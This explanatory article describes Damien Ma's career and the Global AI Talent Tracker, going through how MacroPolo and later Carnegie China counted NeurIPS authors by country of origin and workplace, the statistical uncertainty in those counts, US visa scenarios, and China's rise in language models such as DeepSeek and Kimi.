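# Damien Ma on China's AI ecosystem and the Global AI Talent Tracker

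## Damien Ma, MacroPolo and the first counts of Chinese AI researchers, to 2019

Damien Ma is an analyst of China's economy and technology who directs Carnegie China, the East Asia centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He is best known in AI policy for the Global AI Talent Tracker, a series of studies that count where leading AI researchers studied and where they now work. People cite the tracker because it provides data on a question otherwise argued from anecdote, whether the United States still attracts the people who build AI, many of whom grew up in China. According to *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the National Committee on United States-China Relations' page for a talk by Ma, the share of top researchers working in the United States fell from 46% in 2022 to 34% in 2025, while China's share rose from 27% to 41%. Ma co-wrote the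 edition with the 2025 figures, and colleagues at his former think tank, MacroPolo, led the two before it.

### Ma's career and MacroPolo

Ma started out at H-Line Ogilvy, a public relations firm in Beijing, and later managed publications at the US-China Business Council in Washington. He then became a senior analyst at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. According to his MacroPolo staff biography, *Damien Ma*, his subjects there included energy, commodities, industrial policy and elite politics, and the clients included investors, multinationals and several governments.

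Ma and the economist William Adams argued in *In Line Behind a Billion People* (2013) that economic growth would constrain China rather than empower it, because scarcity would go on shaping the country as it had for most of its history. Pearson released the book in August 2013 with a 2014 copyright date, so catalogues give both years. Three chapters cover scarcity of resources, food and labour, three more cover scarcity of welfare, education and housing, and the last three cover scarcity of ideology, values and freedom. The book isn't about AI, but MacroPolo later took a similar approach to technology by asking which ingredient would run short.

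MacroPolo was the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, a privately funded organisation working on US-China relations. Evan Feigenbaum, the institute's vice chairman, announced it on 29 June 2017 in a letter, Paulson Institute's *Introducing MacroPolo* (2017), which named a team of seven that included Damien Ma, Matt Sheehan and Joy Dantong Ma. Accounts of who founded the think tank differ slightly. An early MacroPolo staff page calls Damien Ma a co-founder and his later biography calls him "the founder", while the speakers' agency WWSG (2024) lists Feigenbaum as a co-founder as well. Damien Ma ran MacroPolo, first as director and then as managing director, until it closed in 2025. He became director of Carnegie China, in Singapore, on 3 December that year, the date of Carnegie Endowment's *Damien Ma Joins Carnegie China as Director* (2025).

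MacroPolo launched with a tracker of the economic reforms Beijing had promised in 2013, a guide to Chinese investment in American states, and a blog. None of these concerned AI. In *MacroPolo Turns Three*, a Paulson Institute interview for the think tank's third anniversary, Ma said he chose its subjects by elimination because a small organization could not be everything to everyone. He also said he wanted more "China" in US-China debates, by which he meant empirical work on the country itself.

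*Supply Chain Jigsaw* (Ma, Song and Thomas, 2020) examined which countries supplied each stage of production for lithium-ion batteries, OLED screens and AI chips. China made 61% of the world's battery cells, while the United States made 9.5%, nearly all of them at Tesla. In chips, Taiwan's contract manufacturers held more than 80% of the world market, while SMIC, mainland China's main contract manufacturer, held 6.6%. Ma and his coauthors concluded that calling a country "competitive" in an industry means little without looking at who controls the industry's inputs.

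MacroPolo's later study, *Are China's VCs All In on Hard Tech?* (2024), covered more than 5,600 investments, worth $54 billion, by China's top 40 private venture capital firms between 2020 and 2023. After Beijing's 2021 crackdown on internet platforms, the number of deals fell by 46% and their value by 54%. The remaining investment shifted towards manufacturing, chips and other physical technology, though the study did not settle whether investors had changed their minds or were only limiting their political risk.

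In MacroPolo's *Remaking "Made in China"* (2021), Sheehan traced the "industrial internet", Beijing's programme for digitising factories, from the State Council to Guangdong province, the city of Huizhou and finally one highly automated television-screen plant. Huizhou alone pledged 100 million yuan (about $14 million) in subsidies for smart manufacturing. Sheehan was wary of reading much into the showcase plant, since national plans and demonstration projects in China often differ greatly from what ordinary businesses do.

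### Talent as one input among several

MacroPolo began its work on AI with ChinAI, a set of interactive web pages. China's government had published a national AI plan in 2017, and Sheehan later recalled, in a profile by the Carnegie Endowment (2021), that there was plenty of concern in Washington about being overtaken but little data on where the two countries stood. ChinAI split "AI capability" into parts that could be examined separately. MacroPolo's *Intro* to the project listed data, talent, companies and government policy. It compared AI to a rocket, with data as the fuel, researchers as the rocket scientists, companies as the firms that build and sell the rockets, and policy as the rules and subsidies around them. MacroPolo planned to add semiconductors as a fifth part, along with a section on Chinese opinion about AI safety and existential risk.

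The verdicts were mixed. Chinese companies had detailed data on each user, because so much of daily life ran through apps such as WeChat, but their data were less diverse than their American rivals'. Start-ups were booming. The national plan had prompted a rush of local efforts to apply AI, but it was too early to say whether it would produce research breakthroughs. Talent looked like the weak point, and MacroPolo's *The Talent* suggested it could be "the key stumbling block in China's AI dream".

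That page also explained what was wrong with earlier attempts to measure talent. They covered only a single moment, and they counted researchers without regard to how good they were. MacroPolo wanted to track movement over time and to distinguish the best researchers from the others. One early attempt followed winners of a doctoral fellowship from Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. Of the 2009 and 2010 fellows who took their doctorates at Chinese universities, nearly half went on to work abroad. But fellowship winners are a small and unusual group, so a more general measure needed a longer list of names.

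### Whom to count, and where

The list came from NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS until 2018), a yearly meeting where much of the important work in deep learning first appears. In 2018 researchers submitted more than 4,800 papers. Reviewers accepted 1,011, about a fifth, and the organisers picked only 30 of those for oral presentations.

MacroPolo used these two cuts to define two grades of researcher. Its tracker calls anyone with an accepted paper "top-tier", meaning roughly the top 20% of the field, and anyone with an oral "elite", meaning roughly the top 2%. The 2019 studies used "upper-tier" for the larger group, and one of them put oral authors in the top 1%. The third edition of the tracker, from Carnegie China, uses "elite" for all accepted authors, which makes it easy to compare the wrong groups. The percentages are somewhat doubtful, and it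 is safer to read "top 20%" as "published at NeurIPS", because acceptance rates rank papers rather than people. Those who submit to NeurIPS are already a select group, and a paper with eight authors adds all eight to the count, whatever each of them contributed.

Conference papers don't record nationality, so MacroPolo used the country where a researcher took a first degree as a stand-in for country of origin. This works because people list their degrees on their web pages, and most take their first degree at home. But someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in California counts as American, unless MacroPolo could also find the person's high school, as in one of the 2019 studies. "Chinese" in a MacroPolo study therefore usually means educated in China until about age 22, regardless of citizenship.

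MacroPolo's May 2019 study counted researchers by the country of their employer's headquarters, not by where they worked. Under this method, the staff of Microsoft Research Asia in China count as American, and a Chinese company's laboratory in California counts as Chinese. The study's share "at US institutions" therefore includes some people who had never left Beijing. Counting by headquarters is useful for studying whose companies own the research, but most readers take these figures to be about visas or brain drain, for which counting by location is better.

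### The counts of 2019

MacroPolo published three studies of NeurIPS authors in 2019, and the Paulson Institute presented the first tracker a year later as a continuation of that work. In the first study, *The AI Race Is Wide Open, If America Remains Open*, Joy Dantong Ma looked up all 113 people who wrote the 2018 oral papers. Of these, 68 (60%) worked at American institutions, four times as many as in Canada, which came second. Only 29% of the 113 had earned their first degree in the United States. More than half of the 68 were therefore immigrants, and more of them came from China than from any other country. Ten of the 113 authors were Chinese. Nine were already in the United States, and the tenth was about to start graduate school there.

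She concluded from this that America's lead in AI rested on importing people, and that the Trump administration was putting that lead at risk by tightening work visas. The count supports the first claim well enough for this small group. She checked every author, so there is no sampling error, but ten people in one year is a small number. In an analysis of the 2017 orals, the researcher Jeffrey Ding had found that 14% of authors were of Chinese origin, compared with 9% in 2018. With groups this small, a few papers could account for the gap.

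In May a colleague of hers extended the work to everyone else who had a paper at NeurIPS 2018. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) counted 955 Chinese-born researchers out of 3,824, about a quarter, so China was much better represented one step below the top. Of the 955, 59% were at US institutions, around 9% were elsewhere and 33% were at Chinese institutions, where none of the ten oral authors worked. Nearly 60% had been to graduate school in the United States, and 78% of those US-trained researchers who had since taken jobs were still with an American employer.

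These figures are estimates from a small sample. MacroPolo drew 69 names at random from the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames and looked them up. Roughly 60 were Chinese-born, and applying that proportion to all 1,087 gives the 955. MacroPolo's stated margin of error, 7.8 points, is consistent with the uncertainty in that proportion. As a share of all 3,824 authors, it amounts to only about two points either way, so "a quarter" is fairly reliable.

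The 59% is less certain, because it describes only the 60 or so people in the sample who were Chinese-born. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives about 12 points when p is 0.59 and n is 60, so the true share could have been anywhere from 47% to 71%. American institutions were still very probably ahead of Chinese ones, but their lead could have been anywhere from 3 points to nearly 50. The 78% is even less certain, because it is based on only 14 people, 11 of whom had stayed with American employers. The study gave it a margin of 22 points. All this is in the study's notes, along with a warning that a single conference could not measure a country's talent.

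Joy Dantong Ma's second study, in July, took the longer view that ChinAI had called for. MacroPolo's *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019) covered ten years of the conference and 15,616 authors. She estimated that about 2,800 of them had taken their first degree in China, that about three-quarters of those now worked outside China, and that some 1,700 were in the United States. These were sample estimates too, with margins of 10% on the first number, 19% on the number abroad and 23% on the number in America. Even the low end of the last range, about 1,320 people, is close to half of all the Chinese-educated authors, so the brain drain was real, if hard to size. (The study gave the American share of those who left as 85%. The unrounded figures in its notes make it 83%.)

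Its other main finding was that China's AI talent had grown tenfold, from about 100 authors in 2009 to nearly 1,000 in 2018. Much of that increase came from the growth of the conference itself. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem*, which reported the study, gave the Chinese share of authors as 14% in 2009 and a quarter in 2018. If 100 authors were 14% of the total, NeurIPS had around 700 authors in 2009, and it had more than 3,900 in 2018. The conference therefore grew five- to sixfold, while China's share of authors did not quite double, which is still a large gain but far less than tenfold.

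The study credited the growth partly to second-tier universities that had opened AI programmes since 2012, and the magazine noted that the biggest jump came between 2017 and 2018, after the national AI plan. The plan can't have contributed much, because most people who published at NeurIPS in 2018 would have started their first degrees well before 2017. Any count of this kind has the same delay. The May study had made this point about American policy, since where Chinese researchers were working in 2019 reflected choices they had made years earlier, before the newer visa restrictions and the prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists could show up in the data.

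## The first Global AI Talent Tracker, 2020

MacroPolo released the first Global AI Talent Tracker on 9 June 2020, days after a presidential proclamation had barred some Chinese graduate students from entering the United States. Matt Sheehan, then a fellow at MacroPolo, led the analysis and co-wrote the study with Ishan Banerjee. Damien Ma ran the think tank but did not write the study. In the Paulson Institute announcement, Ma said policy decisions "need to be informed by sound data" but gave no opinion on visas. Sheehan warned that America would lose its advantage in AI research if it began closing its doors to foreign researchers, including those from China.

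### Drawing the sample

The tracker covers people with papers at NeurIPS 2019. *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021), a blog post quoting the tracker, reports 6,614 submissions from 15,920 researchers. The organisers accepted 1,428 of them, or 21.6%, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). Sheehan and Banerjee sampled 675 authors and looked up where each had earned a first degree, had gone to graduate school and was working. Someone who went from Tsinghua University in Beijing to a doctorate at Stanford and then a job at Google would count as a Chinese-origin researcher who trained in the United States and stayed. Sheehan and Banerjee also included current graduate students, counting them at the universities where they were studying.

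This was a much better sample than the one in Sheehan's May 2019 study. It was nearly ten times as large, and it included people of every origin, so China could be compared with India, Europe and the United States.

Accounts of how they drew the sample differ. *Mapping AI’s Talent Pipeline*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says they picked people at random from the accepted authors. The 2021 blog post says they picked papers at random and then looked up the authors. Paul Mozur and Cade Metz also described "a sample of papers" in their New York Times report on the tracker, which Low (2020) reposted as *Is AI Talent Educated In China But Working In US*.

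If Sheehan and Banerjee sampled papers, the margins of error below are too narrow, because co-authors often work in the same laboratory and many studied in the same country. Four co-authors of one paper therefore tell you less than four authors of four different papers. Statisticians allow for this with a "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people sampled per paper and ρ measures how alike co-authors are (0 means no more alike than strangers, and 1 means identical). For illustration, if m were 4 and ρ were a third, the design effect would be 2, and every margin of error would be multiplied by √2, an increase of about 40%, so a margin of 5 points would become 7.

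MacroPolo also used two different rules to decide where people worked. It went by the employer's headquarters, as in 2019, when breaking down researchers at US institutions, but by physical location when identifying the current country of Chinese-origin researchers.

### Where the researchers came from and where they worked

According to MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), American institutions employed nearly 60% of top-tier researchers, compared with 10.6% for China and 10.2% for Europe. About two-thirds of the researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in other countries, and most of these had come for graduate school. Sheehan returned to the data with Sophie Zhuang, a research assistant at the Carnegie Endowment, in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). They reported that 31% of researchers at US institutions had first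 degrees from the United States, 27% from China, and 11% each from Europe and India.

China was the largest source of top-tier researchers, with 29%, ahead of the United States with 20% and Europe with 17%. Tsinghua produced more of them than any other university. But only 34% of the Chinese-origin researchers were in China, while about 56% were in the United States. Of those who had finished graduate study in the United States, 88% had stayed and 10% had gone back to China.

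About 53% of top-tier researchers worked outside the country of their first degree, and more than half of these came from China or India. ThePrint's *12 per cent of elite AI researchers come from India* reported that almost none of the elite researchers from India worked in India. Only about one in ten researchers with American first degrees had left the United States.

The 29% figure is based on all 675 people and has a 95% margin of error of 3.4 points. The 34% figure is based only on the Chinese-origin researchers, about 196 people (29% of 675), so its margin is nearly twice as wide.

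| Finding | Share | People it rests on | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier researchers at US institutions | 59% | 675 | ±3.7 points |
| Top-tier researchers at Chinese institutions | 10.6% | 675 | ±2.3 points |
| Top-tier researchers of Chinese origin | 29% | 675 | ±3.4 points |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the United States | 56% | about 196 | ±6.9 points |
| Chinese-origin researchers in China | 34% | about 196 | ±6.6 points |

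The American lead is far too large to be a sampling accident, and so is China's lead as a source of researchers. China's 0.4-point lead over Europe as an employer is too small to distinguish from sampling error. The true share of Chinese-origin researchers working in China could have been from 27% to 41%, which matters to anyone using it as the baseline for a trend. Even so, more of them were almost certainly in the United States than in China. The gap between the two shares is 22 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points, or about 18 assuming a design effect of 2.

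The group may have been slightly smaller than 196, because Sheehan and Zhuang counted exactly 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions, and 100 is 56% of about 179. Perhaps Sheehan and Banerjee couldn't find a first degree for everyone in the sample. With 179 people, the margin of error on the 34% rises only to 6.9 points. Sheehan and Zhuang also put the share at Chinese institutions at 37% rather than 34%. Both figures cover the same people, so the difference can't come from sampling and probably comes from how the researchers coded employers and locations.

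The 88% figure is based on an even smaller sample. If only about 100 Chinese-origin researchers were in the United States, including students who had not yet graduated, the calculation included at most about 114 people, and the margin of error is at least 6 percentage points. But the figure has good outside support. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that about nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years.

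Another objection is to the use of conference papers at all. *Global AI Talent Flows* pointed out that Tsinghua and Peking University were the only Chinese institutions on the tracker's list of leading employers, and doubted that they had more top talent than China's large technology companies. Work on putting AI into products at scale often doesn't lead to a NeurIPS paper. Robert Yan, a former Google employee who had joined a start-up in China, told the Times that a start-up engineer had to justify each task and had little room for curiosity, which is one reason Chinese companies might publish less. So the tracker is good evidence about published research in 2019, but weaker evidence about engineering, where China's position may well have been stronger.

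### Three visa hypotheticals

When the tracker came out, Washington was debating much broader restrictions than the proclamation. One proposal would have suspended Optional Practical Training, the programme that lets foreign students work in the United States for one to three years after graduating. A bill in Congress would have banned visas for Chinese graduate students in any science or engineering field. MacroPolo used the sample to estimate what such policies might do, assuming that everyone affected would return to the country of their first degree.

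If the United States rescinded the visas of all international students, it would lose more than 60% of its top-tier AI students and nearly 20% of its top-tier researchers overall. China and India would receive the most returnees. If it rescinded only Chinese students' visas, it would lose 32% of its top-tier students, and the number in China would more than triple. MacroPolo didn't say what share of all top-tier researchers in the US this would be, but its other figures imply that students were a little under a third of the total, which would make the loss about a tenth.

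The most drastic hypothetical covered everyone of Chinese origin who was studying or working in the United States. Removing them would cost the country 29% of its top-tier researchers, more than double the number in China, and cut the American lead over China by two-thirds. (This 29% is a share of researchers in the United States. It happens to match China's share of researchers worldwide.)

If 29% of the people in the American share of 59% leave, that share falls by 17.1 points. If they all go to China, its share rises by the same amount, so the American lead narrows by twice that. The table also shows what happens if some or all of them go elsewhere.

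| Where the affected researchers go | US share | China's share | US lead | Fall in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 59.0% | 10.6% | 48.4 points | – |
| All to China | 41.9% | 27.7% | 14.2 points | 71% |
| Half to China, half to third countries | 41.9% | 19.2% | 22.7 points | 53% |
| All to third countries | 41.9% | 10.6% | 31.3 points | 35% |

The 71% is slightly higher than MacroPolo's two-thirds. It drops to 66% with Sheehan and Zhuang's figure of 27% for the Chinese share at US institutions, so rounding or coding could easily account for the difference.

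Two-thirds is therefore an upper bound on the immediate effect. Canada, Britain and Singapore would gladly have hired these researchers, and anyone who went there would count as an American loss but not as a Chinese gain. Some of the group had probably become American citizens, too, and wouldn't have needed visas to stay. The calculation still counts them as moving to China, because first degrees don't show citizenship. The long-term damage could be greater, because the calculation leaves out students who would have come in later years.

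Sheehan thought the assumption was reasonable enough as a warning. He told the Times that if America stopped welcoming Chinese researchers, "Beijing would welcome them back with open arms." Mozur and Metz cited Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for identifying objects in drone footage, as an example of how much the United States relied on them. According to a person familiar with the arrangement, at least five of the roughly 12 Google researchers on the project in the spring of 2018 were Chinese nationals.

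### What became of the 100 Chinese researchers in the United States

None of the three hypotheticals came to pass, so the sample can only show how many researchers left without a mass expulsion. In 2025 Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had been at US institutions in 2019. They found 87 still at US institutions, 10 at Chinese companies or universities and 3 at institutions in other countries, a loss of a little over 2% a year. The margin of error on the 87% is about 7 points, so the true figure for this generation of researchers is very likely above 80%.

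They had many reasons to leave in those six years. The US government had restricted student visas since 2018, and renewals were often slow. Prosecutors brought cases against Chinese scientists, and many of the cases later collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese reported feeling racially profiled by the US government. The pandemic then made travel between the two countries very difficult. Meanwhile, jobs in China were getting better. Sheehan called the result "honestly quite surprising" in a Nikkei Asia article, KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. He said that in 2025, unlike five or ten years earlier, there were many opportunities to work at the forefront of AI in China.

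Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for American companies, more than half of them at one of the seven largest technology firms, and 40 were professors at American universities. The other 6 were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people whether or not they were still publishing, whereas a new sample of NeurIPS authors would miss anyone who had gone back to China and stopped writing papers.

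The ten who went to China were unusually successful. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then started Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download, and many American start-ups build on them. Counting every researcher equally doesn't show how much is lost when someone like Yang leaves.

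Sheehan still thinks the United States gains far more from Chinese researchers than it loses to espionage. He told Nikkei Asia that nobody can know what share of people are engaged in economic espionage, but that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research. He found it hard to imagine that theft could match a contribution of that size. He wants the government to make it easier for Chinese nationals with doctorates to work in the country. The tracker supports his estimate of the contribution, but his comparison with theft is a judgement, since nobody has measured the losses from theft.

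The follow-up is good evidence that already established researchers rarely returned voluntarily, but much weaker evidence about what they would do if the government forced them out. Of the 13 who left US institutions, 10 went to Chinese ones. If the same share did so in the most drastic hypothetical, the American lead would shrink by 63% instead of 71%. But 13 is a very small sample, and people who leave by choice are more likely than others to want to go home.

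It also leaves out students who never came. Everyone in the group had already reached an American institution and published at NeurIPS by 2019. A student who gave up on an American visa in 2021 and went to graduate school in Beijing is in neither the 87 nor the 10. The share of Chinese-origin researchers working in China can therefore rise quickly without anyone returning. Suppose there are 200 of them, with 34%, or 68 people, in China. If another 200 enter the field in China and nobody moves, the share rises to 67%, or 268 out of 400.

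Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, told the Times in 2020 that the laboratory was already getting significantly fewer applications from Chinese researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang thought a larger share of talented Chinese researchers was choosing to stay in China, though they called the data limited. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025.

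## The second edition and Ma's account of China's AI industry, 2023 to 2024

MacroPolo repeated the count with authors from NeurIPS 2022. Ruihan Huang and AJ Cortese, two senior research associates, were the second edition's main authors, and managing director Damien Ma discussed it in the press. MacroPolo called it a 2023 update, though the Paulson Institute's announcement, *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World's Best and Brightest* (2024), came out on 6 March. Researchers had submitted the papers months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the edition covers people who were publishing before the chatbot boom.

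According to MacroPolo, the conference accepted 2,671 papers, or 25.6% of submissions, up from 1,428 papers in 2019. MacroPolo's summary doesn't give the number of authors sampled, and the Carnegie Endowment describes the sample only as "much smaller" than the 10,000 or so authors in the third edition. *Regional Dives*, MacroPolo's companion breakdown, provides the only other clue to its size, a warning that the sample included fewer than 35 people for the whole Middle East. Without the total, readers can't calculate proper margins of error, but the largest changes would exceed the margin even in a small sample. With 300 people, China's 18-point rise as a country of origin would have a margin of about 7 points.

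### Top-tier and elite researchers in 2022

The results look quite different for top-tier researchers (anyone with an accepted paper) and elite researchers (those with oral presentations). *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, covers the two groups separately and is the source of most of the figures below.

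| Group | Measure | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier | First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| Top-tier | First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Top-tier | Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Top-tier | Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Elite | First degree from China | 10% | 26% |
| Elite | First degree from the United States | 35% | 28% |
| Elite | Working in the United States | 65% | 57% |
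| Elite | Working in China | under 8% | at most 12% |

Press accounts often mixed up the figures for elite and top-tier researchers. MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024) put Chinese researchers at over a quarter of the world's top AI experts, which is correct for the elite group. The New York Times, in a story that also ran as WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.*, put them at almost half, which is correct for the top-tier group. But MIT Technology Review also said that the American share of elite researchers had dropped from three-fifths to two-fifths. That drop was in the top-tier group, and well over half of elite researchers still worked in the United States.

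The American lead over China as a place to work was therefore still at least 45 points among elite researchers. Among top-tier researchers, it had fallen from 48 points to 14, or to 19 using the 2022 shares that Carnegie China later restated. The first edition's figures implied that the lead would shrink to 14 to 17 points if every Chinese-origin researcher in the United States moved to China. No migration on that scale happened. Established researchers rarely went back, so most of the change must have come from new people publishing in China.

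### Who accounts for the American decline

The second edition also reported that 38% of top-tier researchers at American institutions in 2022 had first degrees from China and 37% from the United States, up from 27% and 31%. ITIF took this as a sign of growing American dependence on Chinese researchers. Multiplying these percentages by the American share of all top-tier researchers breaks down the 17-point decline in that share by country of first degree.

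| First degree from | Share of all top-tier researchers who were at US institutions, 2019 | Same, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 15.9% | 16.0% |
| United States | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| Anywhere else | 24.8% | 10.5% |
| Total | 59% | 42% |

Chinese-origin researchers in America made up 16% of the world's top tier in both years. People educated in neither country, such as Indians and Europeans, accounted for about 14 of the 17 points lost. So America's dependence on Chinese researchers grew mainly because other researchers there became scarcer.

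Some of that may result from how MacroPolo counted. The first edition used the employer's headquarters for this breakdown, but *Regional Dives* treats Google's laboratories in London and Zurich as European workplaces. It also notes that most top-tier researchers in Europe outside universities work for American companies. If Huang and Cortese used location for the main count too, some people who seem to have left American institutions never moved, and the fall from 59% to 42% would look steeper than it was.

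A falling share doesn't have to mean fewer people. NeurIPS accepted 87% more papers in 2022 than in 2019. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number of top-tier researchers in the United States rose by about a third, the number of Chinese-origin researchers there nearly doubled, and the number working in China grew about fivefold. ITIF described the competition for talent as largely zero-sum, with China losing one researcher for each one the United States attracts. That is true of any single researcher, but both countries probably gained researchers between 2019 and 2022.

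MacroPolo found less movement between countries. In 2022, 42% of top-tier researchers worked outside their country of origin, 13 percentage points fewer than in 2019. The first edition had put the 2019 figure at 53%, which would make the fall 11 points. A fifth of Indian-origin researchers worked in India, up from almost none in 2019. *Regional Dives* also reported better retention in Germany and France, and said Japan had lost 85% of its top-tier researchers since 2019. MacroPolo warned that the numbers for single countries could be very small, so the Japanese figure may reflect the movements of only a few people.

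### Graduate school and place of work

In Huang and Cortese's data, the country where researchers attended graduate school appeared to be the best predictor of where they ended up working. According to MIT Technology Review, 80% of those who went to graduate school in the United States stayed to work there, as did 90% of those who went to graduate school in China. Ma called this "a bit of a path dependence" in an April 2024 interview on Bloomberg's economics podcast Odd Lots, in the episode *Inside the China-US Competition for AI Experts*. He said people look for jobs near where they study unless few are available or a very lucrative offer draws them away.

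This could explain most of the change in China's retention rate even if researchers abroad became no more likely to return. If, as in the first edition, 90% of Chinese-origin researchers who go to graduate school in China stay there and 10% of those who go abroad come back, then the 2019 retention rate of 34% means that about 30% of Chinese-origin researchers went to graduate school in China. Under the same assumptions, Carnegie China's 2022 figure of 57% means that about 59% did.

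That doesn't prove graduate school is the cause. Someone who hopes to work at Google has a good reason to apply to Stanford, and someone who can't get an American visa will study and work elsewhere. The 80% may not last. By 2025, KrASIA reported, Chinese companies including Ant Group and Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS to recruit returnees, and a doctoral student at the University of Texas guessed that 30% of the AI researchers around them went back to China.

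Huang attributed China's growth to the country expanding its AI teaching while building an industry to hire the graduates. China's education ministry made AI a separate undergraduate major in 2018, and Ma told the Times that universities had since added more than 2,000 AI programmes, over 300 of them at the most elite institutions. But the first students entered in 2018 and graduated in the summer of 2022, only a few months before the conference, so few could have had papers there. The new majors therefore can't account for much of the 18-point rise, and any large effect would come in later years.

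The part of Huang's explanation about industry fits the dates better. Three more Chinese universities and one company, Huawei, had joined the tracker's list of leading institutions since 2019. Ma mentioned Zhejiang University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University as examples of strength beyond the two best-known universities, Tsinghua and Peking. These institutions could train and employ researchers without waiting for the new undergraduates.

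### Ma's account of the industry

On Odd Lots, Ma said MacroPolo had begun by asking what a country needs for a strong AI industry, and had settled on three things: computing power, training data and people. MacroPolo chose to count people because nobody else had looked at them closely. The think tank's earlier ChinAI project had also listed companies and government policy. Ma left both off his list, but he relied on them heavily to explain why researchers move.

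Ma thought top researchers went where they could do the most ambitious work, and that pay followed from that. He said Europe "punches way below its weight" because it lacks an industry that offers such work, and that most of the top researchers in Britain worked for the American-owned Google DeepMind. He also recalled a survey on a Chinese social media site in which AI workers valued the freedom to pursue their own ideas, though he wasn't sure he remembered it correctly. He thought the United States still offered that freedom by default. In his only remark on AI regulation, he said governments debating it should bear in mind how much top researchers want to work in a dynamic industry. He didn't say which rules he would support or oppose.

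Ma was less consistent about why more Chinese researchers were staying home. Early in the interview he called the reason "pretty simple", saying that China had been building its own AI industry and people go where the jobs are. He was more cautious when co-host Joe Weisenthal asked about American immigration policy. He said the pandemic had distorted everything for three years, and he couldn't say definitively whether the cause was better retention efforts, the pandemic or immigration problems. He hoped the next edition would make the pattern clearer. The second answer is better because the tracker records where people were in 2019 and 2022, and all of these causes would have pushed the numbers in the same direction.

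He was also sceptical about the boom in AI degrees. In his view, Chinese industries go through a policy cycle and then a market cycle. Beijing promotes a field, universities open programmes and parents steer their children towards it. Then the market corrects, and there are more graduates than jobs. Ma expected this to happen to what he called "middle AI technicians", people who can write Python and check data but aren't researchers. He said China had already had a decade-long "college bubble", and he blamed it for leaving so many young people out of work. He thought computer science or mathematics was a better route into AI than an AI degree.

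Ma's boldest forecast was that China would use AI mainly in manufacturing, robotics, energy, healthcare and biotechnology, and much less for chatbots. He said generative AI was "probably not as copacetic" with China's system of government. He had similarly told the Times that many of the new degree programmes were about AI in industry and manufacturing. He also cited MacroPolo's finding that Chinese venture capital had moved from software to hardware. As a future test of the two countries' relative strength, he suggested robotics, where a commercial success would require both good software and good manufacturing.

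### Chinese language models after 2024

The forecast about generative AI has held up badly, and there were already signs against it when Ma spoke. In March 2024, MIT Technology Review described Kimi, Moonshot AI's chatbot, as the most hyped generative AI app in China. Kimi could take in more than 2 million Chinese characters at once, and Baidu and Alibaba were promising to match or beat that.

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up founded in 2023, released R1, a reasoning model that briefly matched the best American one. Fudan University, summarising a 2026 report on the state of AI, reported a performance gap of about 2.7% between the two countries' best models and said the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025. Ma's view was reasonable at the time, because the United States released 61 top-tier models in 2023 and China released 15, according to the same summary.

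Ma's description has changed accordingly. In September 2026 he and Binyi Yang wrote that Chinese developers soon followed each new American frontier model with an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that "nips at the heels" of the American lead. According to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma called China's AI industry "formidable" and cited the language-model makers DeepSeek and Moonshot as examples.

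Ma was partly right. He acknowledged in 2024 that some start-ups were pursuing chatbots, and he predicted that Chinese companies nobody had yet heard of would put a lot of money into AI. He also expected China to invest heavily in industrial AI, which it may be doing. But he greatly overestimated how much political control would hold back generative AI.

### Who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek is also a test of whether researchers trained in China can build frontier models. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to look up the 223 researchers credited on the company's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 (55%) had been only at Chinese institutions, and 49 (24%) had been at an American one at some point, 31 of them for just a year.

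They repeated the exercise for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, after DeepSeek had published two more major papers. The pool had grown to 356 authors, and 145 of the 271 with known affiliations (53.5%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. But this was true of only 10 of the 31 people who had worked on every paper, so most of the core team may have had some experience abroad. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes too far in saying that DeepSeek's team was "entirely educated in China".

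Some of the OpenAlex matches look doubtful. Zegart and Johnston list DeepSeek authors whose current employers include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. OpenAlex has probably merged different people with the same name, which happens easily with Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet. Such errors would add foreign careers that DeepSeek's staff never had, so the home-trained share could be higher than 55%. On the other hand, OpenAlex takes affiliations from publications, so it would miss anyone who studied abroad without publishing. The author lists also include people who weren't researchers. DeepSeek's V3 paper credits 30 people for labelling data and 17 for business and compliance work.

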